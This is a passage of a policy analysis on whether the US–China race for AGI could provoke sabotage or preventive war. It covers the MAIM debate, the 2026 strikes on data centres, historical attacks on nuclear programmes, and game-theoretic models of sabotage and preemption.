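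A leader's striking phrase can be weak evidence of what a government believes. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than Trump's slogan. But Russia has since remained far behind the United States and China in advanced AI, and has spent its resources on other things, including a long war. Either Putin did not mean it literally or he concluded that Russia could not compete, and we can't tell which from his statement alone.

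Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of what governments believe than statements are, and both great powers act as though AI is useful and leading in it is important. There is weaker evidence that either government as a whole thinks AGI is near, although some American officials apparently do, and weaker evidence still that either expects AGI to overcome nuclear deterrence. If these impressions are correct, neither government currently has much motive for a preventive attack.

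Governments' and militaries' beliefs about AGI could change quickly. The release of a chatbot helped to alarm senior members of the Biden administration, and a more dramatic demonstration could have a greater effect on people who had paid little attention. In Two Moonshots, participants had to decide within one session whether to believe a company that said it had built AGI. Real leaders might have more time, but they would also have to predict a rival's reaction. Even a president who thought AGI would change little might worry that Beijing disagreed and was preparing to attack. Chinese leaders who read about American plans to bomb data centres have a similar reason to worry about Washington.

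## Whether a rival's project can be detected and stopped short of war

A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI might be able to stop the project without a war. It would have to see the danger in time, share with its rival some idea of what counted as going too far, damage the project badly enough to matter, and avoid provoking a violent response. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on both the United States and China being able to do all this.

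Critics mostly accept that a frightened state would want to sabotage its rival's AI, but they doubt it could do so reliably. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, such as clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. They argue that AI sabotage lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test for a strategy that does not rely on retaliation. Their reply resolves the concern about identifying an attacker, but most of the list still matters because a saboteur must still see the project, know when to act and succeed.

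### Seeing the project in time

Large data centres are hard to hide. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map purportedly showing the site's location, which wasn't public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. American and Chinese intelligence agencies could presumably locate such sites at least as well.

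It is hard to tell from outside a building what the AI inside can do. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that took far less money and equipment to develop than the leading American ones.

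A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, such as, in Arnold's example, a national cloud computing service for which China had stockpiled chips. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 out of 100 large projects are real bids for dominance, and that analysts flag 90 percent of these and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. They would flag about 14 projects, of which only four or five would be real bids. A government that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one about two times out of three.

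Secrecy would make the problem worse. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might spread training across many sites or build underground. Arnold adds that a state expecting sabotage would have good reason to understate its progress, and that a rival's spies could use the same access to monitor a project or steal from it. Michael Mazarr recalls that he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller feared in an earlier RAND commentary that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

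Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the companies' security is lax and that intelligence agencies need little excuse to exploit it. This is a good answer for Chinese spying on American projects, at least for now. It is weaker for American spying on Chinese projects, because Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate, although leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. If China could monitor American projects much better than the United States could monitor Chinese ones, the two would not deter each other equally.

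Inspections would help, but in *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls relying on threats of sabotage to obtain them circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it has to make a believable threat before it can get them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with what each country can do alone, including espionage, and to develop into international verification later. That would solve the problem if spies could learn enough at the start, but the shift to verification would have to happen before AI companies improved their security.

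### Agreeing on what goes too far

Even a government with excellent intelligence would need to decide when to act. Critics worry about *salami slicing*, in which a state moves towards a forbidden goal in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. If AI made research 5 percent faster each month, research would be ten times faster after about four years, though no month would look very different from the one before.

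Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this leaves too little time, because a system that writes ordinary software by itself could quickly start improving AI. But he also sees problems with an earlier line, because developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to make the same judgements from outside the company.

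Hendrycks and Khoja cited the American warning against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, as a vague line that works. Oscar Delaney, who followed up his article with Wildeford in the IAPS paper, gives another example. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot.

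Both examples show that a vague threat can work, but they involve obvious events. Everybody would notice a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, even if nobody knows how serious it must be to provoke retaliation. AI research that becomes a little more automated each month produces no such obvious event.

Delaney's other suggestion, that a state begin with a small act of sabotage, deals with this better. The state would warn its rival that it had gone too far and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja also regard early sabotage as a last way to show a rival where the line is. The warning would come too late to prevent sabotage, but it might still prevent something worse.

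Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Other countries could monitor these activities far more easily, but limiting them would also hold back AI that threatened nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, so they may disagree with Abecassis less about where to draw the line than about whether threats could get governments to accept it.

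### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

Strategists distinguish deterrence by *denial*, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by *punishment*, which convinces it that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial. MIRI's Abecassis notes that denial is usually more stable, but may be too weak to deter a state unless failure is almost certain. He expects sabotage only to delay AI projects, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier version.

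Stuxnet, which *Superintelligence Strategy* takes as a model, shows how limited the damage can be. According to Abecassis, the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. Iran's enrichment programme survived, and outsiders can only estimate how long the attack delayed it. If an AI project lost 11 percent of its chips and slowed in proportion, a six-month training run would take about three weeks longer. To delay the run by six months, a saboteur would have to disable half the chips at the start and keep them out of action.

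AI chips vary in design and belong to several companies, so malware might spread less easily among them than it did at a single Iranian plant, and operators could turn off the power. But an attacker might gain more by destroying trust in AI systems than by destroying chips. Delaney suggests that China could corrupt American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so. A government would hesitate to use an AI system for military planning if it thought an enemy had tampered with it.

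Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that physical attacks could stop a rival's project either, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that computing power for AI is currently very concentrated, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr are considering how to destroy a country's whole AI industry, which would require hundreds of successful attacks, while the others are considering how to delay its most advanced project, which might require only a few.

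Even a high chance of failure might not deter a government that expected a large enough prize. If superintelligence were worth 20 times what the project cost, and sabotage had a 90 percent chance of ruining it, the expected payoff would still be twice the cost. A cautious government might refuse that gamble, as Abecassis recognises. But Rehman and his colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined state. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but *Superintelligence Strategy* originally described a standoff in which no state would dare to attempt such a project.

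### What real attacks on data centres have done

In 2026, wars in the Middle East and Ukraine gave some idea of how well data centres withstand attack. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike nearby damaged another in Bahrain. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. The disruption at first seemed local and limited, but Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

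Amazon divides each region into several *availability zones*, clusters of data centres far enough apart to back each other up. In April, the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. By then, services in Bahrain had been down for about five months, and the company promised an update in early 2027. It gave no date for restoring the Emirati zone, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026).

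*Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, in The Times of Israel, reports that the attacks affected some banking operations, but that most customers had moved their work abroad before the Bahrain region failed. In Kyiv, a Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Chris Stokel-Walker, writing in Scientific American, found that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026), in The New Voice of Ukraine, reports that a Russian ballistic missile destroyed another Ukrainian data centre on 19 October, and that its owner, Datagroup, said it could not restore the site.

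In October, Ukrainian drones also hit three Russian data centres owned by the technology company Yandex, disrupting email, payments and navigation, according to Mint's *Decoded*. The buildings held three supercomputers with advanced American chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export restrictions. Mint says the long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain.

These attacks suggest that even cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for a long time, but that its work can often continue elsewhere. A leading AI project would be harder to move than a bank's website. Russia's largest data centre, which Ukrainian drones partly knocked offline, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone is meant to have 1,000 megawatts. Few places have that much spare capacity,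 so an attack on a giant AI data centre might delay its work for longer than the attacks on Amazon delayed most of Amazon's customers.

But a saboteur might not get many chances. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials now plan to spread most of a 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country. They are also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish the cost of the changes. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against this kind of fortification, but the Iranian strikes made it attractive within months. Frelinger and Mueller, who want AI industries to be more resilient, would welcome it. An American government that had suffered one serious attack on its AI would probably do the same as the Emiratis.

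### Keeping sabotage from becoming a war

Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might be able to deter sabotage of its AI projects. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Washington uses such warnings to deter attacks very similar to those MAIM requires China to threaten. If fear of the response keeps Chinese leaders from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep them from attacking American data centres.

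Physical attacks would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles at the United States, Washington apparently could not know that they were non-nuclear. The country attacked might also infer a broader aim than the attacker had, because the same computers can support both the economy and the armed forces.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder to reduce this danger, but if hacking caused only delays, a desperate state would have to escalate or give up. They themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

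The recent attacks on data centres don't show what would happen if one great power bombed another's data centre in peacetime. Ukraine struck data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, without provoking a nuclear response. According to Mint, it was retaliating for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities, so these attacks have tended to provoke more of the same. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for years, and Iran and the United States had been at war for days when Iranian drones first hit Amazon's data centres. Delaney expects that bombing a rival's data centre would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

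MAIM also works only if the leading state backs down. Delaney thinks the United States probably would, because Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But a president might worry about looking weak, or might not believe the threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Wildeford and Delaney describe a very different American strategy of promising massive retaliation, fortifying data centres and concealing progress. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. If Beijing attacked anyway, a president who had promised to retaliate would find it very hard to back down.

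In the IAPS paper, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the MAIM argument. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China expected this, he puts the chance that it would resort to sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome MAIM predicts.

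The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This includes the cases in which a great war would be most likely, though the attacks might end without one. These are one researcher's judgements, and his definitions may make deterrence look less likely to succeed than he thinks it is. He counts the second step as happening only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. A Chinese threat so convincing that no attack was necessary would therefore count as a failure.

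### When AI does the research

Automated AI research would make a dangerous project harder to recognise. A company that wants a much better model today usually needs more chips, electricity and buildings, which satellites can see. Automated researchers might use the company's existing computers to find better algorithms. A data centre could look much the same from outside whether its AI was answering customers' questions or designing a more powerful model. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests watching what AI companies' scientists do, but this would reveal less once AI did most of their work.

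Governments would also have less time to respond to a rival's project. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an intelligence agency needs four months to confirm that a rival has automated its research, and the agency's government needs two more to decide what to do. If the rival takes a year to get from automated research to superintelligence, the government has six months left for sabotage. If the rival takes four months, the government decides two months after the rival has superintelligence.

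A government that feared being too late could act on weaker evidence, but it would then attack harmless projects more often. AI Frontiers' Arnold describes how this could become a spiral in which each side thinks that seeming close to superintelligence might provoke the other to attack, and so sees a reason to attack first.

Automating AI research could make sabotage more damaging but leave governments less time to decide on it. A company whose data centre is bombed today still has its researchers. If AI systems do the research, destroying their computers would also stop much of that work, at least until the company can run copies elsewhere.

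The speed of AI progress also affects the motive for sabotage. Delaney points out that China might not notice very fast progress in time, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. He thinks development over months or years would probably give China both the motive and the time to act. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, MAIM would have little to prevent. Abecassis worries that automated research could instead move too fast for anyone to respond.

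In that case, Hendrycks and Khoja would fall back on earlier limits, which depend on inspections that governments would have to set up before research accelerated. In August 2025, Arnold objected that the AI tools meant to carry out the inspections did not exist. Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later that early work on verification looked promising.

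## When states have struck first, and what models and exercises predict

Since 1945, several governments have had to decide whether to destroy a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. These decisions are the closest historical parallel to deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project, because leaders had to judge an unfinished technology from incomplete intelligence.

Rendall and colleagues, citing Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War*, observe that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. Before nuclear weapons, great powers sometimes fought each other out of such fears. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted war with Russia sooner rather than later because he expected Russian rearmament to make victory impossible within a few years. Historians still disagree about how much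 this fear contributed to the First World War. There have been fewer clear examples between great powers in the nuclear age, and some notable decisions not to attack.

### The Soviet and Chinese programmes

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soon after the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy a hostile country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman never adopted this policy. In 1946 the United States had only about nine bombs and little idea where the Soviet nuclear facilities were, and a war might have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953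 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The Soviet test increased some Americans' support for preventive war. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb facilities in a week if ordered to. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether the United States had a duty to fight before the Soviet arsenal grew, but his administration also rejected preventive war in 1954.

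President Kennedy considered an attack on China's nuclear programme more seriously. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) describes American officials considering air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. A State Department study concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

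American analysts had expected China's first atomic bomb to contain plutonium, but the Chinese had used enriched uranium. An attack aimed mainly at plutonium production would therefore have missed the source of the uranium. Someone planning to bomb AI data centres could make a similar mistake by attacking the largest site while the most important research was elsewhere.

In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. China by then had a small nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union never attacked, but the threat frightened many Chinese leaders into leaving Beijing that October and helped bring China into border talks. China kept its nuclear programme. MAIM would require a larger concession than joining talks, because a government would have to give up a technology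 it regards as decisive.

### What Kennedy chose in Cuba

Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that leaders will risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The country's most senior officers thought the missiles would seriously change the military balance, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they would make little difference because the Soviet Union could already hit American cities with missiles based at home. President Kennedy was especially worried that accepting the missiles would make him look weak.

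Kennedy chose a naval blockade, although many of his advisers at first preferred air strikes. The air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile, and even one surviving missile might have been able to hit an American city. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to back down. He withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

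The crisis supports Rendall and colleagues' claim that leaders will accept a considerable risk of nuclear war. But Kennedy accepted that risk in stages, starting with a measure that killed nobody, and he could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its side of the bargain because American aircraft photographed the missiles as ships carried them away. Photographs couldn't show that a government had deleted every copy of an AI model. A president who chose a limited response to a rival's AI project might therefore have to decide whether to escalate without knowing whether the response had worked.

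### Attacks on weaker countries

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which French engineers were building near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear weapons that would threaten Israel's survival. He also had to act before the reactor started running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not retaliate. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that the attack led Saddam to start a secret weapons programme.

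In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor in its eastern desert and asked the United States to destroy it. President Bush refused. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building contained a reactor, but had little confidence in the existence of a wider Syrian weapons programme. Israel bombed the site itself that September and did not admit it until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors value covert sabotage of AI projects for a similar reason.

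The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a much larger preventive war. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had set off extensive debate about preemptive and preventive attack, and American leaders rewrote their national security strategy (RAND 2006). President Bush and his advisers called their policy preemption, but Iraq wasn't about to attack the United States. They said they expected Saddam to acquire nuclear weapons and perhaps give dangerous weapons to terrorists. American inspectors later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Leaders also had other reasons for invading, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of an Iraqi bomb influenced them.

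By June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could soon build a bomb, though American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah during 2024, which made attacking Iran less dangerous. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June, using heavy bombs against underground enrichment sites.

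President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that it had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The earlier bombing had evidently not resolved the conflict, which fits Leventoğlu and Slantchev's point that preventive wars are hard to end when the loser can rebuild.

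Israel and the United States struck targets in countries that had no nuclear weapons and could not have destroyed the attacker in return. The Soviet Union and China also had no nuclear weapons when American leaders first thought about attacking them, but each had a huge army and could have drawn the United States into a long war. No state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme in peacetime to stop that rival from growing stronger. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would be much more like the attacks that leaders decided against.

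### The trouble with counting cases

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled the best-known systematic data on attacks against nuclear programs in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). The data cover cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were generally more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies diverged widely.

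An American government might see two of these conditions in China, which is autocratic and has very different foreign policy aims. The two countries also fought each other in the Korean War. But Fuhrmann and Kreps asked when states would attack countries without nuclear weapons, so we can't use their data to estimate how much a Chinese or American nuclear deterrent would reduce the risk. The wartime attacks in their data are also less useful for understanding how a war would start.

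Any such count also misses some of the most important cases. A leader who rejects an attack after one private conversation may leave no record, so historians will undercount decisions to hold back. Some governments may never have started a weapons programme because they feared an attack. Others hid their programmes or waited until a powerful ally would protect them. The cases historians can study are therefore those in which a government started a programme despite the risk of attack and a rival discovered it.

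Even if ten comparable crises between nuclear powers had all passed without a preventive attack, the true chance of an attack in each could still be as high as about 26 percent. At that rate, ten peaceful outcomes in a row would happen 5 percent of the time. This calculation treats the crises as independent and equally dangerous, which real ones never are, and none of them would have involved a technology that might make nuclear retaliation impossible. The historical record suggests that preventive attacks on strong countries are uncommon, but it can't give a reliable probability of one over AI.

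### What would make leaders attack an AI project

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash used this history to study AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which develops a list of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applies it to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios for preventive military action and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

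The four variables are how much leaders expect power to shift, how well different kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival becoming strong enough to make excessive demands without fighting. The table applies these variables to two of the historical cases and to an AI project in a nuclear-armed country.

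| Variable | China in 1964 | Iraq in 1981 | A rival's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Most American officials expected a modest one | Begin expected a threat to Israel's survival | Anything from modest to decisive |
| Chance that force would work | Doubtful, because of gaps in intelligence | High for one exposed reactor | High for one data centre, doubtful for a whole programme |
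| Cost of attacking | A possible war with a very large country | Low, with Iraq busy fighting Iran | Possible nuclear retaliation |
| Expected conflict with the rival | Possible, but many officials expected China to be cautious | Very likely, in Begin's view | Varies greatly between leaders |

Burdette and Demelash take an approach similar to Powell's condition, but they also consider whether an attack would achieve anything. A government might believe that a rival's AGI would ruin it and still hold back because bombing would delay the rival by only a month. It might also attack over a smaller threat if it had an easy and reliable way to remove that threat, as Israel thought it did in Syria.

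The RAND researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to quickly cause explosive economic growth and give its owner decisive military advantages, and if they expect the first country's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight.

A government would also have to believe that an attack could succeed without causing the disaster it was meant to prevent. The researchers imagine leaders who fear being at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and who think they can use force without starting a general war. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack. If the target were China or the United States, the belief that the war would stay limited may be the hardest of these to justify, though leaders have made worse misjudgements.

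Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries in *Import AI 430* (2025) that telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack, though keeping them uninformed seems irresponsible to him. But an adviser who convinces a president that AI could be decisive can also explain how uncertain that is, and how a rival might misread American preparations. A president who first learned about AI's power from a rival's demonstration would have much less time to consider either point.

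RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical Risks in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence") draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation to argue that uncertainty about AGI may lead leaders either to fear the worst because they can't rule it out, or to refuse to take a large risk against a danger they can't measure. In 1964, American leaders doubted both the danger and the remedy, and they waited. The Bush administration emphasised the danger of waiting for certainty about Iraq, and invaded. According to the paper, the danger could continue after one country has built AGI, when others begin to challenge its lead.

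### Why a monopoly might be more dangerous than the race for one

RAND finds that a country with AGI seems more likely to attack others before they catch up, to preserve its monopoly, than a country without it is to attack a rival to stop it from gaining one. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns attacks by the trailing state on an unfinished project.

In a commentary, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes why a country with the only AGI might strike first. The country could put enormous numbers of AI experts to work on developing new missiles and breaking through its enemies' cyber defences, and could send out millions of AI-piloted combat drones. It might decide to attack because it believed it could defeat every other country now, but not for long. LawAI calls this a preemptive attack, though political scientists would usually call it preventive.

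In this case, the country with AGI would be the declining state in Powell's theory, because its advantage would disappear as others caught up. Suppose the earlier illustrative figures are reversed, so that this country has a 95 percent chance of winning a war now and a 50 percent chance after its rival catches up. Suppose also that it could disarm the rival now without suffering any damage, and that the rival would lose 0.4 in a later war. The theory then predicts war, because the left side of Powell's condition, 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.095, is larger than the right side, 0.05 + 0 = 0.05.

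The condition for war held by a much smaller margin in the earlier example of a trailing state attacking before its rival could disarm it, where the figures were 0.9025 and 0.90. The trailing state had to attack while its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the country with AGI could use AGI to make its attack safer for itself. The country with AGI would also know more about what AGI could do, because it would have a working system.

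These figures hold only if the country with AGI can disarm its rival. If that country expected a war to cause damage worth more than 4.5 percent of everything in dispute, the condition would fail and a peaceful deal would be possible. The rival's surviving nuclear forces could do far more damage than that. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike therefore count against a war to preserve a monopoly as much as against a war to prevent one.

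The American nuclear monopoly, the obvious historical comparison, ended without an American attack on the Soviet Union. A country with an AGI monopoly might have more reason to attack than Truman did, because AGI might give it far more military power than Truman's nine bombs gave him, and better intelligence about its rival. But it could instead keep improving its AI and hope to stay ahead. It would also have less to fear than a country facing someone else's monopoly, since a rival that caught up might only restore an even balance.

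RAND compared two unlikely events, but even an unlikely war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people. The researchers recommend making attacks harder by spreading AI work across hardened data centres with spare capacity. This would help protect a leading project from a trailing state. It would do less to protect a trailing state from attack by a country with AGI, unless the trailing state had protected its own data centres in time.

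### Why the countries in Root's model sabotage each other

In the first of Philip Root's models, which RAND published in June 2026, the United States and China face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth.

Sabotage can be attractive even though it reduces growth, as a simple example with figures that are not Root's shows. AI would add 10 to each economy. Sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 7. Each government values its own growth, plus half of its lead over the other country or minus half of its deficit.

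| What the countries do | Growth | Value to each government |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one sabotages | 9 for it, 3 for the other | 12 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both sabotage | 2 each | 2 each |

Sabotage raises a government's payoff from 10 to 12 if the other country cooperates, and from 0 to 2 if the other country also sabotages. Both governments therefore choose sabotage and get 2 each, though they would each get 10 if both cooperated.

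The result depends on how much governments care about being ahead. If w is the weight a government gives to its lead, k is what sabotage costs it and h is the harm to the rival, sabotage pays when:

**w(h − k) > k**

With these figures, sabotage is worthwhile only if w is greater than one sixth. Governments that cared only about their own growth would leave each other alone. Governments would also hold back if sabotage did them more harm, for instance because the victim was likely to retaliate. Anyone who builds such a model has to assume these values, and neither government has published its own. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects this description of the AI race altogether.

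### Repetition and preemptive strikes

Cooperation would be easier in the sabotage example if the governments faced the same choice repeatedly. A government that betrays a cooperative rival gains 2 immediately, but it loses 8 in every later round if both then sabotage each other permanently. Cooperation can survive if the governments weight the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one.

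In later models, Root adds repeated choices, wonder weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each increases competition and instability. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated choices could support caution while AGI remained far enough away. Such models can disagree partly because a breakthrough may let the country that cheats avoid punishment.

If the next round in the example counts 90 percent as much as the present one, a government that cheats gains 2 now but loses 72 in total from later sabotage, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. But if cheating also gave it an even chance of obtaining a wonder weapon worth 150, its expected gain would rise by 75 to 77, which is more than it would lose. The prospect of a long relationship restrains a government only if it expects the terms to stay similar.

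A government that waits to see whether its rival will cooperate may also lose the ability to respond if the rival launches a preemptive strike. Spare capacity and nuclear forces that could survive an attack would reduce that danger. No government can be patient in a model where the first strike always succeeds, but much of the instability disappears if the model assumes that it rarely does. Root's findings about preemption are therefore most useful as a warning about what would happen if AI made first strikes more effective.

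### When shared danger encourages cooperation

Root's final model is more encouraging. It adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for the two to cooperate on nonproliferation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that if the winner takes almost everything, the size of the shared catastrophe has no effect on whether a country launches AGI or delays. The paper treats the launch as an option that each country can use at any time. Waiting is normally valuable under uncertainty because a country can learn more before it commits, but when the winner takes almost everything, a country that waits may lose its chance.

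For example, suppose a country expects its rival to launch AGI and could race for an even chance at a prize worth 100. If the shared danger reduces every country's payoff by 40, racing is worth 10 on average and standing aside is worth −40. If the danger reduces payoffs by 60, racing is worth −10 and standing aside is worth −60. The country races in both cases, although in the second it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had launched. *Strategic Preemption* calls the conditions that produce the second case the "suicide region" and finds that a larger catastrophe widens it.

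The two models can both be right about different situations. In the sabotage example, suppose each act of sabotage adds 3 to the danger facing both countries. A government that sabotages would gain 2 and lose 3, so it would do better not to sabotage, whatever its rival did. But if the danger would be the same either way, it would not affect the government's choice. Shared danger encourages a country to hold back when doing so would reduce the danger, or when it expects its rival to respond in kind.

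Inspections have a similarly mixed effect in *Strategic Preemption*. They slow the race while countries are developing AGI, but create instability near the end, when one country might break out of the agreement and finish first. An agreement could reduce this instability by making the final stage slow or easy to interrupt, for example by keeping the necessary chips under joint control.

### What exercises can add

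Exercises let people argue about choices that modellers have to reduce to a few numbers. RAND says on its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI page that it has run hundreds of "Day After" AGI simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners to prepare them for disruption caused by advanced AI. This is a sensible use of exercises, but an exercise meant to teach people about a crisis may be designed differently from one meant to estimate how often that crisis would lead to war.

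In the Two Moonshots exercise, which was part of this series, people who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Predd and colleagues also found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two advisers could therefore disagree about whether to act immediately because they had different technologies in mind. A president's staff could resolve some of that disagreement before a crisis by agreeing on which AI abilities would worry them.

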